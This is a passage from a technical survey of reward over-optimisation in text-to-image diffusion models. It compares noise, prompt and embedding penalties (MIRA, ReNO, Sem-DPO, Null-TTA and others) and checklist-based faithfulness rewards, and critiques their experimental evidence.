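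Because of the shuffling, the average of this penalty over all possible orders depends only on which values z contains, not on how they are arranged, and the same is true of DNO's penalty. Sorting a genuine draw of random noise from smallest to largest would leave either average unchanged, although the generator would now receive a smooth ramp. In one test, the penalty by Hwang and colleagues did turn a checkerboard into something like noise, possibly because each new shuffle pushes the values in a different direction and gradually scrambles them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a low penalty does not guarantee that the noise is Gaussian.

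Even a perfect test of this kind could not check the picture's content. If the base generator omits the fly from one picture in twenty, then one ordinary noise in twenty produces a picture without the fly, and the optimiser can move to such a noise without penalty. Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish pictures outside the generator's normal range from pictures within it that exploit a flaw in the reward, and they designed their penalty only for the first kind.

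### MIRA and the claim about closeness

MIRA, the method that Zhai and colleagues published in October 2025, tries to hold the picture in place instead of the noise. They argue that two noises can be close together and still lead to very different pictures. Their proof uses a toy generator that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds fresh noise with variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from starting values z₁ and z₂ is about

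(θ² − 1)/(2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)²

With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, this is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 and 50 nats for θ = 100, so no distance in noise is safe for every generator. But for any one generator in the example, the divergence still shrinks to zero as the two noises approach each other. The argument also doesn't apply to DNO, whose penalty depends on whether the noise looks random, not on how far it has moved.

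Let z⁰ be the first noise and p(x | z) the distribution of pictures x that can follow from noise z. MIRA's loss is

L(z) = −(score of x) + β · KL( p(x | z) ‖ p(x | z⁰) )

The meaning of the KL term depends on which noise z includes. If z is only the starting noise, the sampler still adds fresh noise at each step, so z and z⁰ each produce a distribution of pictures, and the divergence between the two distributions is finite. But the experiments follow DNO and optimise the fresh noise too, so each z produces only one picture. The divergence is then zero if the picture is unchanged and infinite if it changes at all, so it cannot be used to weigh a small change against a gain in reward.

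Zhai and colleagues call the KL term intractable and replace it with an approximation, which they derive in the appendix. They begin with the same upper bound as DPOK, the divergence between whole sampling paths. If only the starting noise changes, this bound has a simple exact form. Each later step depends only on the current noisy picture, so the two sets of paths differ only in how they take the first step, and the bound is

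‖μ(z) − μ(z⁰)‖² / (2σ²)

where μ is the average result of the first step and σ² its variance. This is easy to compute and can never be negative.

The appendix instead arrives at a formula with gradients of log-probabilities. Let gₜ be the gradient for the noisy picture at step t and σₜ² the variance of that step, and define

A(z) = Σ σₜ² ‖gₜ‖²

In the derivation, both terms of the penalty are computed on the path that starts from z. The published algorithm instead computes A(z⁰) once, on the path of the first picture, and uses β · [A(z⁰) − A(z)] as the penalty. Since A(z⁰) is constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, so the algorithm effectively adds β · A(z) to the reward. The penalty is negative whenever A(z) exceeds A(z⁰), although a KL divergence can never be negative. Zhai and colleagues observed small negative values and attribute them to sampling variation.

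Under the appendix's definition of gₜ, each term in A(z) equals the squared length of the fresh noise at that step. The penalty would then compare the lengths of two sets of noise, much as ReNO does, but it would always favour longer noise. If the program instead uses the network's estimate of the gradient, A(z) depends on how much noise the network detects across the steps. Neither version compares the new picture with the first one.

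### What MIRA's experiments show

Whatever the reason, the penalty does keep the pictures closer to ordinary ones. Zhai and colleagues compared optimised pictures with 900 ordinary ones from Stable Diffusion 1.5 using CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of pictures. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO. They ran 50 rounds of optimisation per picture with a 100-step sampler, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The next table gives average target rewards for the animal prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Darkness, one of these rewards, is a simple formula that favours dark pixels.

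| Target | No optimisation | Best-of-50 | MIRA | DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.37 | 6.11 | 5.65 | 9.04 |
| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.321 | 0.285 | 0.287 |
| PickScore | 20.39 | 21.37 | 21.16 | 25.57 |
| Darkness | 0.087 | 0.353 | 0.894 | 1.044 |

The strongest evidence for MIRA comes from optimising images for darkness. With a prompt for a white cat, DNO made the picture almost completely black and the cat disappeared, while MIRA darkened the scene and kept the cat. MIRA achieved 84% of DNO's gain in darkness on average across the animal prompts. GPT-4o rated MIRA's pictures above DNO's in 64% of comparisons, with a standard error of seven percentage points.

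MIRA achieved only 8% of DNO's gain on the aesthetic predictor. The most striking result comes from this setting, where people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's 80.30% of the time. The 100 volunteers chose the picture they would rather receive, weighing faithfulness against looks, so their votes don't measure faithfulness alone. They also didn't compare MIRA's pictures with the unoptimised ones, whose aesthetic scores MIRA had barely raised. GPT-4o compared them and preferred MIRA's for 60% of the 45 prompts, but its instructions were to mark down vivid colours and strong sharpening, which favours a method that stays close to ordinary output.

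A fairer test would stop DNO once it reaches MIRA's score and compare the pictures then. Zhai and colleagues mention that early stopping would also give higher CLIP similarity at lower reward, but they don't report that comparison. Their results therefore show that light optimisation against the aesthetic predictor works better than heavy optimisation, but not that the penalty causes the improvement. Best-of-50 also outscored MIRA on all three learned rewards in about a third of the time, although GPT-4o preferred MIRA's pictures in 62% of comparisons when the aesthetic predictor was the target.

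MIRA's advantage was smaller on newer generators. When HPSv2 was the target, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 55.75% of the time on SDXL, and to ReNO's 63.35% of the time on the one-step SDXL-Turbo.

MIRA-DPO extends the method to rewards that have no gradient, such as how small a picture's file becomes after JPEG compression. The program generates two pictures from two noises and labels the one with the higher reward the winner. With D_w and D_l for the approximate divergence of the winner and loser from their own first versions, it minimises

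−log σ( β · (D_w − D_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls as D_w grows, so the winner gains from moving away from its starting point. MIRA penalises exactly this movement. The reward only decides which picture is the winner, and the loss does not indicate which change would shrink the file. In the published examples, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit, MIRA-DPO kept the animals recognisable while DNO's pictures became almost blank. Two examples are too few to tell why.

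### Sampling instead of climbing

DNO has no natural stopping point, because a higher score is always better, so someone has to choose when to stop. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) presents DAS, a method with a fixed target. It aims to draw images from the reward-tilted distribution, which is the optimal distribution when a model is retrained with a KL penalty.

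*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes DAS, which denoises several pictures, called particles, in parallel, all from ordinary random noise. At each step, it estimates the finished picture from each noisy one, scores the estimate and shifts the next step along the reward gradient. It gives each particle a weight that corrects for the shift, and particles with large weights can replace those with small ones. The reward has no influence at the start and gradually gains strength, which makes sense because early estimates are blurry. As the number of particles grows, the weighted pictures converge to the tilted distribution. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) targets the same distribution but focuses on choosing better starting noise.

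In practice, runs use few particles. Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same time per picture as DAS with eight particles. When the target was the aesthetic predictor, GPT-4o chose DAS for 28 of the 45 prompts, a lead that could be due to chance. When the target was brightness or darkness, it chose MIRA about four times in five. The base generator rarely produces very dark pictures, so eight particles may be too few to find a good one.

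DAS is also limited by the distribution it targets. In the example where the base generator leaves out the fly once in a thousand times, a perfect sampler at β = 0.25 would produce almost only pictures without the fly. Kim, Kim and Park illustrate over-optimisation in their conference slides mainly as a loss of variety, which sampling is well suited to preventing, but sampling doesn't correct a reward model that prefers the wrong content.

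### When the first picture is already wrong

ReNO's results show how often the first picture needs more than small changes. GenEval checks pictures with an object detector, which ReNO does not optimise for. The table gives the share of SD-Turbo's pictures that passed before and after optimisation.

| Requirement | First picture | After ReNO |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 51% | 82% |
| Number of objects | 38% | 60% |
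| Colour of each object | 14% | 33% |
| Relative position | 7% | 12% |

ReNO could make these corrections because its penalty allows any noise of normal length, including noise that produces a quite different picture. The reward models probably explain why position improved only slightly. Eyring and colleagues found that generators of very different sizes ended up with similar results, and they suspect that the reward models' poor handling of word combinations limits those results.

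A penalty that measured distance from the first picture, as MIRA's loss is meant to, would discourage such corrections, because adding a fly that the first picture lacks would count as drift. MIRA's main tests used single animals, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 can usually draw, so staying close to the first picture did little harm. On prompts that combine an animal with an object, MIRA's win rate over best-of-50 was 55%, compared with 62% for single animals. Against DyMO, which also steers towards the objects and relations in the prompt, its win rate fell from 54% to 47%. The standard errors reach ten points, so these declines are only suggestive.

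The choice of reference matters most for hard prompts. In the earlier example of six chairs, the base generator gets the number right 5% of the time, so a penalty for moving away from the first picture holds the result close to a wrong count in 19 cases out of 20. At least one of 50 fresh draws is correct 92% of the time, so a program could select that picture first and then penalise distance from it. This works only if the score ranks the correct picture highest, and on the TIA2 benchmark ImageReward and PickScore sometimes ranked pictures with the wrong count above correct ones.

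## Distance penalties on the prompt and its embedding

A penalty for differing from the first picture can preserve that picture's mistakes. The prompt is a safer reference because it is what the user asked for. A program that raises the score by changing the prompt's words or embedding could therefore be penalised for moving too far from the original. Whether the picture then stays faithful to the prompt depends on how the program measures distance and whether the generator draws what the text describes.

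### Promptist and its capped relevance term

Users of early diffusion models found that adding phrases such as "highly detailed" and "sharp focus" made pictures more attractive. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small language model, Promptist, to add such phrases automatically. It first learned from 90,000 prompts on Lexica, an online gallery, which the researchers paired with simpler versions of the same prompts. Reinforcement learning then maximised

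aesthetic gain + relevance − 0.2 · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the user's prompt, y the rewrite, π the rewriter in training and π₀ the rewriter after the first stage. The aesthetic gain is the aesthetic predictor's average score for pictures made from y, minus its average for pictures made from x. The relevance of each picture made from y is

min(20 · CLIP − 5.6, 0)

where CLIP is the picture's similarity to x. Comparing the picture with x is important. If the program compared it with y, the rewriter could shorten "six chairs" to "a chair" and lose nothing.

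At a CLIP similarity of 0.24, the relevance term is 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8. At 0.28 it is 0. At 0.32 it would be 0.8, but the cap reduces it to 0. Similarity above 0.28 therefore adds nothing to the reward, while each hundredth below it lowers the reward by as much as losing a fifth of an aesthetic point. Like the cap in the ICT labels, this cap removes the incentive to strip detail from a picture.

The last term is a KL penalty that keeps Promptist close to π₀, which learned to write like experienced Lexica users. It doesn't measure distance from the user's prompt. Promptist added "digital painting", "concept art", "illustration" and several similar phrases to "The roof is wet from the rain". The penalty for these additions is probably small, because π₀ adds such phrases too.

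On prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26 and CLIP similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. At 0.26 the relevance term is −0.4, which the aesthetic gain outweighs, so the total reward still rises. Hao and colleagues consider 0.26 relevant enough, although their formula penalises pictures below 0.28. The fall could mean lost content or only added detail. The human votes don't show which, because the three annotators judged which pictures were more pleasing. The paper also reports no run without the relevance term or the KL penalty, so it compares only whole methods.

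Hao and colleagues noticed two kinds of drift. Long rewrites sometimes gave attractive but misleading pictures, especially for very short prompts, so they varied the maximum length during training. The rewrites were also biased towards artwork over photographs, because most Lexica prompts name an artist.

A later comparison supports the second observation. In *ReNeg*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Promptist on the HPSv2 benchmark's four prompt groups. Average HPSv2.1 scores rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points for animation, concept art and paintings, but fell from 25.6 to 24.3 for photographs. A rewriter that adds "digital painting" to a request for a photograph would produce this pattern.

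### Does rewriting reduce fidelity?

GenEval measures faithfulness to the prompt more directly than preference scores do, because it checks only the requested content. *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Lee and Ye, 2025) used it to compare three prompt rewriters on SDXL-Turbo. The first was a vision-language model with no special training. The second, RePrompt, had learned by reinforcement learning to write one new prompt before sampling starts. The third was the paper's own method, PromptLoop, which can replace the prompt several times while the picture takes shape. In training, it receives an estimate of the finished picture each time. Both trained methods used a reward that combined ImageReward, a vision-language model's judgement, and some rules about format and length.

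| Rewriter | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.777 | 0.292 |
| Untrained model | 0.521 | 0.642 | 0.289 |
| RePrompt | 0.510 | 0.788 | 0.291 |
| PromptLoop | 0.548 | 0.852 | 0.294 |

RePrompt raised ImageReward slightly but lowered GenEval by more than three points, so rewriting a prompt can raise a preference score while the image loses requested content. PromptLoop avoided this loss and also raised GenEval slightly on two generators it had not trained with, from 0.543 to 0.551 on SDXL and from 0.421 to 0.440 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

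This is more likely due to the repeated rewriting and the view of the unfinished picture. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the target, allowing several rewrites raised the score from 0.434 to 0.491, and adding the view of the picture raised it to 0.632. Closeness to the user's wording doesn't explain the result, because the KL term in PromptLoop's objective, as written, compares the rewriter with its own recent version. Like clipping, this term slows each update without tying the rewrite to the original prompt.

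Lee and Ye suggest that words may protect against reward hacking because they are discrete and abstract. This is plausible for flaws that depend on exact pixel patterns, which a prompt can hardly specify. But words offer no such protection for content, which can change with an edit as small as deleting the word "fly".

### Sem-DPO's weight on distant rewrites

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, bring the distance between the two prompts into training. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of outputs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For 50,000 prompts, a rewriter proposed alternatives, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew them, and ImageReward decided which rewrite in a pair won. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, DPO minimises

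L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function and π₀ the rewriter before this stage. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. Here β limits movement away from π₀, which again is a rewriter and not the user's prompt.

Sem-DPO multiplies the loss for each pair by

W = exp(−α · d(x, y_w))

where d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two prompts' embeddings. The main experiments use α = 8. A winner at distance 0.1 then keeps 45% of its influence on training, and one at distance 0.3 keeps 9%.

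W determines how much the rewriter learns from each pair, and the program computes it once, before training starts. It never pulls a rewrite back towards x, so it is not strictly a proximity penalty. It also doesn't depend on the loser's distance. If the loser kept the fly and the winner dropped it, training still favours the winner, though more weakly.

The abstract describes a guarantee that rewrites stay within a "provably bounded neighborhood" of the original text. The proof concerns the picture G(y) that the generator makes from the rewrite. With e for an encoder that turns texts and pictures into vectors in one shared space,

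‖e(x) − e(G(y))‖ ≤ ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ + ‖e(y) − e(G(y))‖

The left side is the distance from the user's prompt to the final picture. The first term on the right is the distance between the two prompts, and the second is the generator's error in drawing y. Mohamed and colleagues assume that this error is below a small constant ε for every prompt.

The inequality is the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. It holds for every rewriter, including one trained with plain DPO, and the proof sets no limit on how far apart the two prompts can be. ε is also not small in CLIP's space. In these experiments, the similarity between a prompt and its own picture was about 0.27, which gives a distance of 1.21 for vectors of length 1. A rewrite at cosine distance 0.1 adds 0.45. The resulting bound of 1.66 rules out almost nothing, because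 it allows a CLIP similarity as low as −0.37, far below any average in the experiments.

The experiments are more informative than the proof. Mohamed and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters and the older GPT-2, on the same pairs both with and without the weight. This isolates the weight's effect much better than a comparison with an unrelated method. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the user's prompt for 200 prompts from each collection.

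| Rewriter | Prompts | No rewriting | DPO | Sem-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | COCO | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.262 |
| Qwen | DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.248 | 0.263 |
| Qwen | Lexica | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| GPT-2 | COCO | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.264 |
| GPT-2 | DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| GPT-2 | Lexica | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.260 |

Plain DPO lowered similarity in all six cases. Sem-DPO recovered all of the loss in four and part of it in the other two. The abstract reports gains over DPO of 8 to 12% for CLIP similarity and 5 to 9% for preference scores, but the detailed results show gains of 2 to 10% for CLIP similarity, 0.5 to 12% for HPSv2.1 and 0.4 to 4% for PickScore. The published version of *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds a third language model and repeats the figures from the first abstract.

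Sem-DPO's advantage is modest when measured prompt by prompt. Its picture had the higher CLIP similarity for 53.5% of prompts, DPO's had the higher similarity for about a third, and the rest were tied. CLIP similarity is also a weak measure here, because Sem-DPO's weight seems to rely on CLIP embeddings, and the paper reports no human votes on fidelity. The rise in HPSv2.1 and PickScore is more independent evidence that the rewrites improved.

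As Mohamed and colleagues enforced closeness more strictly by raising α, CLIP similarity peaked at about 0.272 at α = 4, then fell to 0.270 at α = 8 and 0.266 at α = 15. They explain that a very high α removes too many useful examples. Part of the benefit may also come from training on fewer effective examples, whichever they are. Randomly shuffling the same weights among the pairs would test this.

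### Following the gradient into the embedding

A program can optimise the embedding directly, without choosing words. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents every prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, and a reward model's gradient can adjust each of these 59,136 numbers. FLUX's starting noise has only slightly more, at 65,536, so the embedding is hardly a small or safe space to search.

In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, Deckers, Peters and Potthast tried the simplest version, with no penalty. Their program starts from the prompt's embedding and follows the gradient of a score, such as the aesthetic predictor's. Small changes to the embedding usually made small changes to the picture's content and style, but these could add up until the picture no longer fitted the prompt. The number of steps that gave the best picture varied between prompts, so they left it to the user to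 watch and decide when to stop.

Deckers and colleagues also found that many points in this space don't work as embeddings. If the vectors are too long or too short, the picture is corrupted. When the target was blur or sharpness, long optimisation produced artefacts, which they think may happen because the gradient leads away from the embeddings that the generator saw in training.

Ye, Wedel and Zhang (2025), in *IPGO*, leave the prompt's own vectors unchanged and insert ten new ones before them and ten after. The program builds the new vectors by mixing 300 learned basis vectors and applying two rotations, under three constraints:

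- **Range.** Each mixing coefficient stays between −1 and 1, which limits the length of the new vectors.
- **Orthonormality.** The basis vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
- **Conformity.** The average of all the vectors, old and new, should equal the average of the prompt's own vectors.

The conformity constraint is meant to preserve meaning. In practice it is a penalty equal to 0.001 times the squared distance between the two averages. Since the old vectors don't change, the averages agree whenever the new vectors have the same average as the old ones. One new vector can therefore move a long way without changing the penalty if another moves equally far in the opposite direction.

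The researchers tested combinations of the constraints on 60 prompts, with CLIP similarity as the target. Without any constraint, the optimised pictures scored 0.277. The range constraint alone raised this to 0.310, adding the conformity constraint lowered it to 0.301, and all three constraints together gave 0.322. The test isolates the constraints, but it measures how well they help the optimiser reach its target, not whether they would keep the requested subject in the picture when the target is something else, such as attractiveness.

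One example suggests that distance penalties might not keep images true to the prompt. For the prompt "cat", with the aesthetic predictor as the target and 30 new vectors on each side, the images showed a cat for the first several steps but a person later, even with the conformity penalty applied. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the large number of new vectors and recommend using fewer for short prompts. The small weight on the conformity penalty may also have contributed.

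### TextCraftor's alignment constraint

TextCraftor changes the text encoder itself, so its effects carry over to every prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *TextCraftor*, a different team from the one behind ReNeg, trained the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by backpropagation from several reward models. They call one part of the objective a constraint, but it is an extra reward:

CLIP similarity = cosine between the picture's vector and the trained encoder's vector for the prompt

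This formula doesn't compare the new embedding with the old one. The term rewards agreement between text and picture, so training can raise it either by changing the picture to suit the text or by changing how the text encoder represents the text to suit the picture. The picture encoder stays fixed, which limits the second way but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers ran a test with and without the constraint, using each of three rewards in turn as the target. Each row of the table gives the average score on that row's target.

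| Target | Before training | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.49 | 9.35 | 5.82 |
| PickScore | 18.19 | 23.42 | 18.85 |
| HPSv2 | 0.267 | 0.318 | 0.286 |

Without the constraint, the generators trained on the aesthetic predictor and PickScore tended to make one kind of picture whatever the prompt. Training on HPSv2 did less damage. With the constraint, the example pictures followed their prompts for all three scores.

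The constrained runs also kept only 9% of the aesthetic gain, 13% of the PickScore gain and 36% of the HPSv2 gain. They may look better only because they were optimised less, which is also a problem in the comparison between MIRA and DNO. An unconstrained run stopped at an aesthetic score of 5.82 would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

People preferred the full method to untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 72% of 1,632 prompts when they judged quality and fidelity together. Because this comparison tested the whole method, including its mixture of rewards, it provides little evidence about the constraint alone.

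### Null-TTA and the empty prompt

The null-text embedding offers a way to change the picture without touching the user's prompt embedding. In classifier-free guidance of strength w, replacing this embedding, ∅, with a new one, ∅′, changes the guided noise prediction by

−w · [ε(z, ∅′) − ε(z, ∅)]

Because of the minus sign, the picture moves away from whatever ∅′ describes. Users already exploit this by writing "distorted" or "low resolution" in place of the empty prompt. The same effect can remove requested content. If ∅′ described insects, the picture would move away from insects even if the prompt still contained the word "fly".

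ReNeg learns ∅′ by maximising HPSv2.1 over many prompts, with no distance penalty. On a set of 1,632 varied prompts, HPSv2.1 rose from 25.7 to 29.2. Two scores outside the training objective also rose, PickScore from 18.4 to 19.9 and the aesthetic score from 5.23 to 5.45. Optimising this embedding can therefore improve held-out scores without a penalty, perhaps because the same ∅′ is used for every prompt and so can't be fitted to the peculiarities of a single picture. Li and colleagues report occasional deviations from the prompt, which they attribute to the base generator.

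Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, instead optimise ∅′ separately for each picture. Their method, Null-TTA, adjusts it at every sampling step to maximise

λ₁ · R − λ₂ · a · ‖ε′ − ε‖² − [λ₂/(2s²)] · ‖∅′ − ∅‖²

R is the reward model's score for an estimate of the finished picture. The second term measures how much the guided noise prediction has changed. Here ε′ is the prediction under ∅′, ε is the original prediction, and a is a factor that depends on the sampling step. This term is the stepwise KL penalty used in retraining, applied to one picture. The third term is the squared distance between the two null-text embeddings, and s² sets its strength. For HPSv2 and PickScore, the settings are λ₁ = 100, λ₂ = 0.002 and s² = 0.01.

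Both penalties weaken as sampling proceeds. After k steps, the program multiplies λ₂ by

max(2 − 1.008ᵏ, 0)

which is 1 at the start, 0.51 after 50 steps and 0 from step 87 onwards. In a run of 100 steps, the last 13 therefore have no penalty at all. The number of adjustments per step grows over the same period, for example from 5 to 55, so optimisation is most intense when nothing restrains it. Kim and colleagues chose this schedule because estimates of the finished picture are unreliable early on. Since layout settles early, it should protect composition better than colour and texture, much like annealed importance guidance.

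The next table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the target, alongside those of DNO, which optimises noise, and DAS, which samples from the reward-tilted distribution.

| Method | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.339 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.396 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.871 |
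| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.946 |

Null-TTA leads on every score, but its gain on PickScore, the score it optimises, is implausibly large. On PickScore's usual scale, the new picture scores 9.7 points higher than the unoptimised one, which means predicted odds of about 16,000 to 1 that a person would prefer it. People are never that unanimous about pictures, so much of the gain probably exploits errors in PickScore. The held-out scores also rose, which suggests that the pictures did improve, though by much less.

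Sixteen people ranked the three optimised versions in 800 comparisons. They put Null-TTA first 42% of the time, DNO 31% and DAS 27%. They judged overall visual quality and did not see the unoptimised picture, so the study does not measure fidelity to the prompt or whether optimisation improved the picture.

These comparisons also test whole methods, including parts unrelated to embeddings. Null-TTA, for example, draws three candidates at each sampling step and keeps the one with the highest score. In a run with HPSv2 as the target, removing this selection lowered the held-out ImageReward score from 0.741 to 0.585. The base generator scored 0.332, so selection accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

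### What happens when Null-TTA's penalties change

Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the two penalties and kept the rest of the method fixed. They optimised for HPSv2 and used ImageReward as the held-out reward. The first column of the table gives the initial weight on embedding distance, λ₂/(2s²), calculated from their settings. The second gives the weight, relative to its default, on changes in the noise prediction.

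| Embedding distance | Noise prediction | HPSv2 (target) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.343 | 0.642 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.303 |
| 0.1 (default) | 1 | 0.346 | 0.741 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.781 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.787 |
| No optimisation | – | 0.279 | 0.332 |

This is better evidence for a penalty than most studies of test-time optimisation provide. All five optimised runs, including those with a strong penalty, reach nearly the same target score, yet their ImageReward scores range from 0.30 to 0.79. Stopping early therefore can't explain the difference.

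The separate effect of each penalty is less clear. With a strong penalty on embedding distance, making the prompt penalty five times larger changed almost nothing. With a weak one, cutting the prompt penalty to a fifth raised ImageReward from 0.303 to 0.642, although weakening a protective penalty should lower the score. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, and the paper doesn't report the spread, so the 0.303 may be an outlier. Without that result, the benefit of closeness is still visible but much smaller.

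ImageReward also scores fidelity and appearance together. To show fidelity separately, Kim and colleagues give example pictures for six kinds of difficult prompt, with prompts such as "Nine marbles arranged in a perfect square". Null-TTA follows these prompts better than its competitors, but we can't tell from six chosen examples how often it does so.

Null-TTA did less well when the reward conflicted with image content. Optimising for a small JPEG file reduced the average size from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89. DNO produced smaller files, averaging 30 kilobytes, with a lower ImageReward of −1.54. The penalties and the choice of embedding may have limited this loss, but they did not prevent it.

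Kim and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to the space it searches. They argue that the text encoder gives this space a structure in which movements are meaningful, so the optimiser can't rely on meaningless noise patterns. The ReNeg experiments cast some doubt on this. When Li and colleagues used their learned ∅′ as an ordinary prompt, the generator produced muted pictures without clear content, further from normal images than those from the empty prompt. The embedding worked well, but apparently not by describing anything recognisable. A text encoder maps real sentences to a tiny part of the space, and gradient updates can move the embedding outside it.

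### Near in embedding, far in meaning

Sem-DPO compares two whole prompts, IPGO compares averages of vectors, and Null-TTA measures distance from the embedding of an empty prompt. That embedding is the same whatever the user asked for, so distance from it can't indicate whether the image still contains what the prompt described.

Sem-DPO's distance comes closest to comparing meanings, but Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on cosine distance reflecting meaning. An encoder that averaged one fixed vector per word would give "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" identical embeddings, at distance zero. It would also place "a street without cars" close to "a street with cars", because the prompts share every word but one, and "three dogs" close to "four dogs".

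Real encoders take word order into account, so the distances won't be exactly zero. But CLIP's training seldom required it to tell such sentences apart. CLIP did little better than chance on the counting prompts in the TIA2 benchmark. This is only indirect evidence on numbers, because the benchmark compares texts with pictures, and either the text encoder or the image encoder may be at fault. The main experiments behind Sem-DPO, IPGO and Null-TTA don't measure distances between prompts that differ only in roles, negation or number.

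Such a test would be easy to run, and its result matters because Sem-DPO's weight falls exponentially with distance. If swapping the dog and the cat moves the prompt by 0.02, while adding a fitting description of the garden moves it by 0.3, then at α = 8 the swapped version would get a weight of 0.85 and the richer one 0.09. The swapped version would count about nine times as much in training, even though it contradicts the user's request and the richer one respects it.

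Large distances can be harmless or even necessary. Lee and Ye illustrate their method with a rewriter that expands "A photo of cat" into a black and white cat with green eyes and a blurred background, which adds a lot of information without contradicting the prompt. In the DPOK experiments, "Four roses" tended to produce pictures related to a brand of whiskey. A rewrite that specified four rose flowers in a garden would be further from the user's words but closer to what most users mean by them.

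An unchanged prompt has a distance of zero under all of these measures, but the image can still be unfaithful to it. In the ReNO experiments, SD-Turbo used unaltered prompts before optimisation and got the number and position of objects wrong more than half the time.

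## Rewards that check the image against the prompt

Staying close to a starting prompt, noise sample or base generator is at best indirect evidence that a picture shows what the user asked for. A vision-language model can check the finished picture directly. Promptist's relevance term was an early, crude version of this check because it relied on CLIP similarity. Ban and colleagues go much further by rewarding a generator both for human preference and for passing two checklists written for each prompt. They withhold the preference reward when a detector finds a known exploit in the picture.

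### Turning a prompt into questions

The first checklist covers faithfulness and comes from *Arena-T2I Hard*, an earlier paper by much the same team. Before training starts, a language model breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions about single visible properties. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", it asks:

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red?
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue?
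5. Is the cat sitting on the chair?

Some questions depend on others. If the picture has no cat, questions 2 and 5 count as failed, and the judge, a vision-language model, is not asked them. If the picture shows a red dog on a blue chair, a judge that took every question separately might accept the colour and the pose and give the picture four out of five. With the dependencies, the picture gets two. Generators trained without the dependencies won 45.8% of comparisons against generators trained with them.

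The reward is the share of questions answered yes. The 10,000 training prompts have about 182,000 questions, or 18 each on average. A missing subject lowers the reward far more than a missing detail, because every question about that subject also fails. But a picture that fails only one of 18 questions still scores 0.94, even if the user cared most about that one.

The judge also makes mistakes, more often when the right answer is no. Qwen3.5-27B, the judge chosen for training, agreed with 92% of one person's answers to 1,810 such questions about 100 pictures. But the two best judges recognised only 81% to 85% of the unmet requirements, and a weaker one recognised 49%. An optimiser can exploit the cases where the judge wrongly answers yes.

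### Preference alone and faithfulness alone

*Arena-T2I Hard* includes training runs that each used a single reward. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% but did not improve HPSv3 or PickScore.

They also trained on the checklist and PickScore together. The next table shows the share of questions each generator passed on 310 difficult prompts, with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge. The third row combines PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward.

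| Training reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| Four preference rewards | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| PickScore and checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Preference training with HPSv3 lowered faithfulness to the prompt for one generator and raised it slightly for the other. The checklist brought a much larger gain for both, and adding more preference models did not match it. In a study with 1,899 human votes, people preferred the combined version of Stable Diffusion to the untuned one 55.9% of the time and to the PickScore version 56.2% of the time. Voters chose the picture they liked better overall, so these figures don't measure faithfulness alone.

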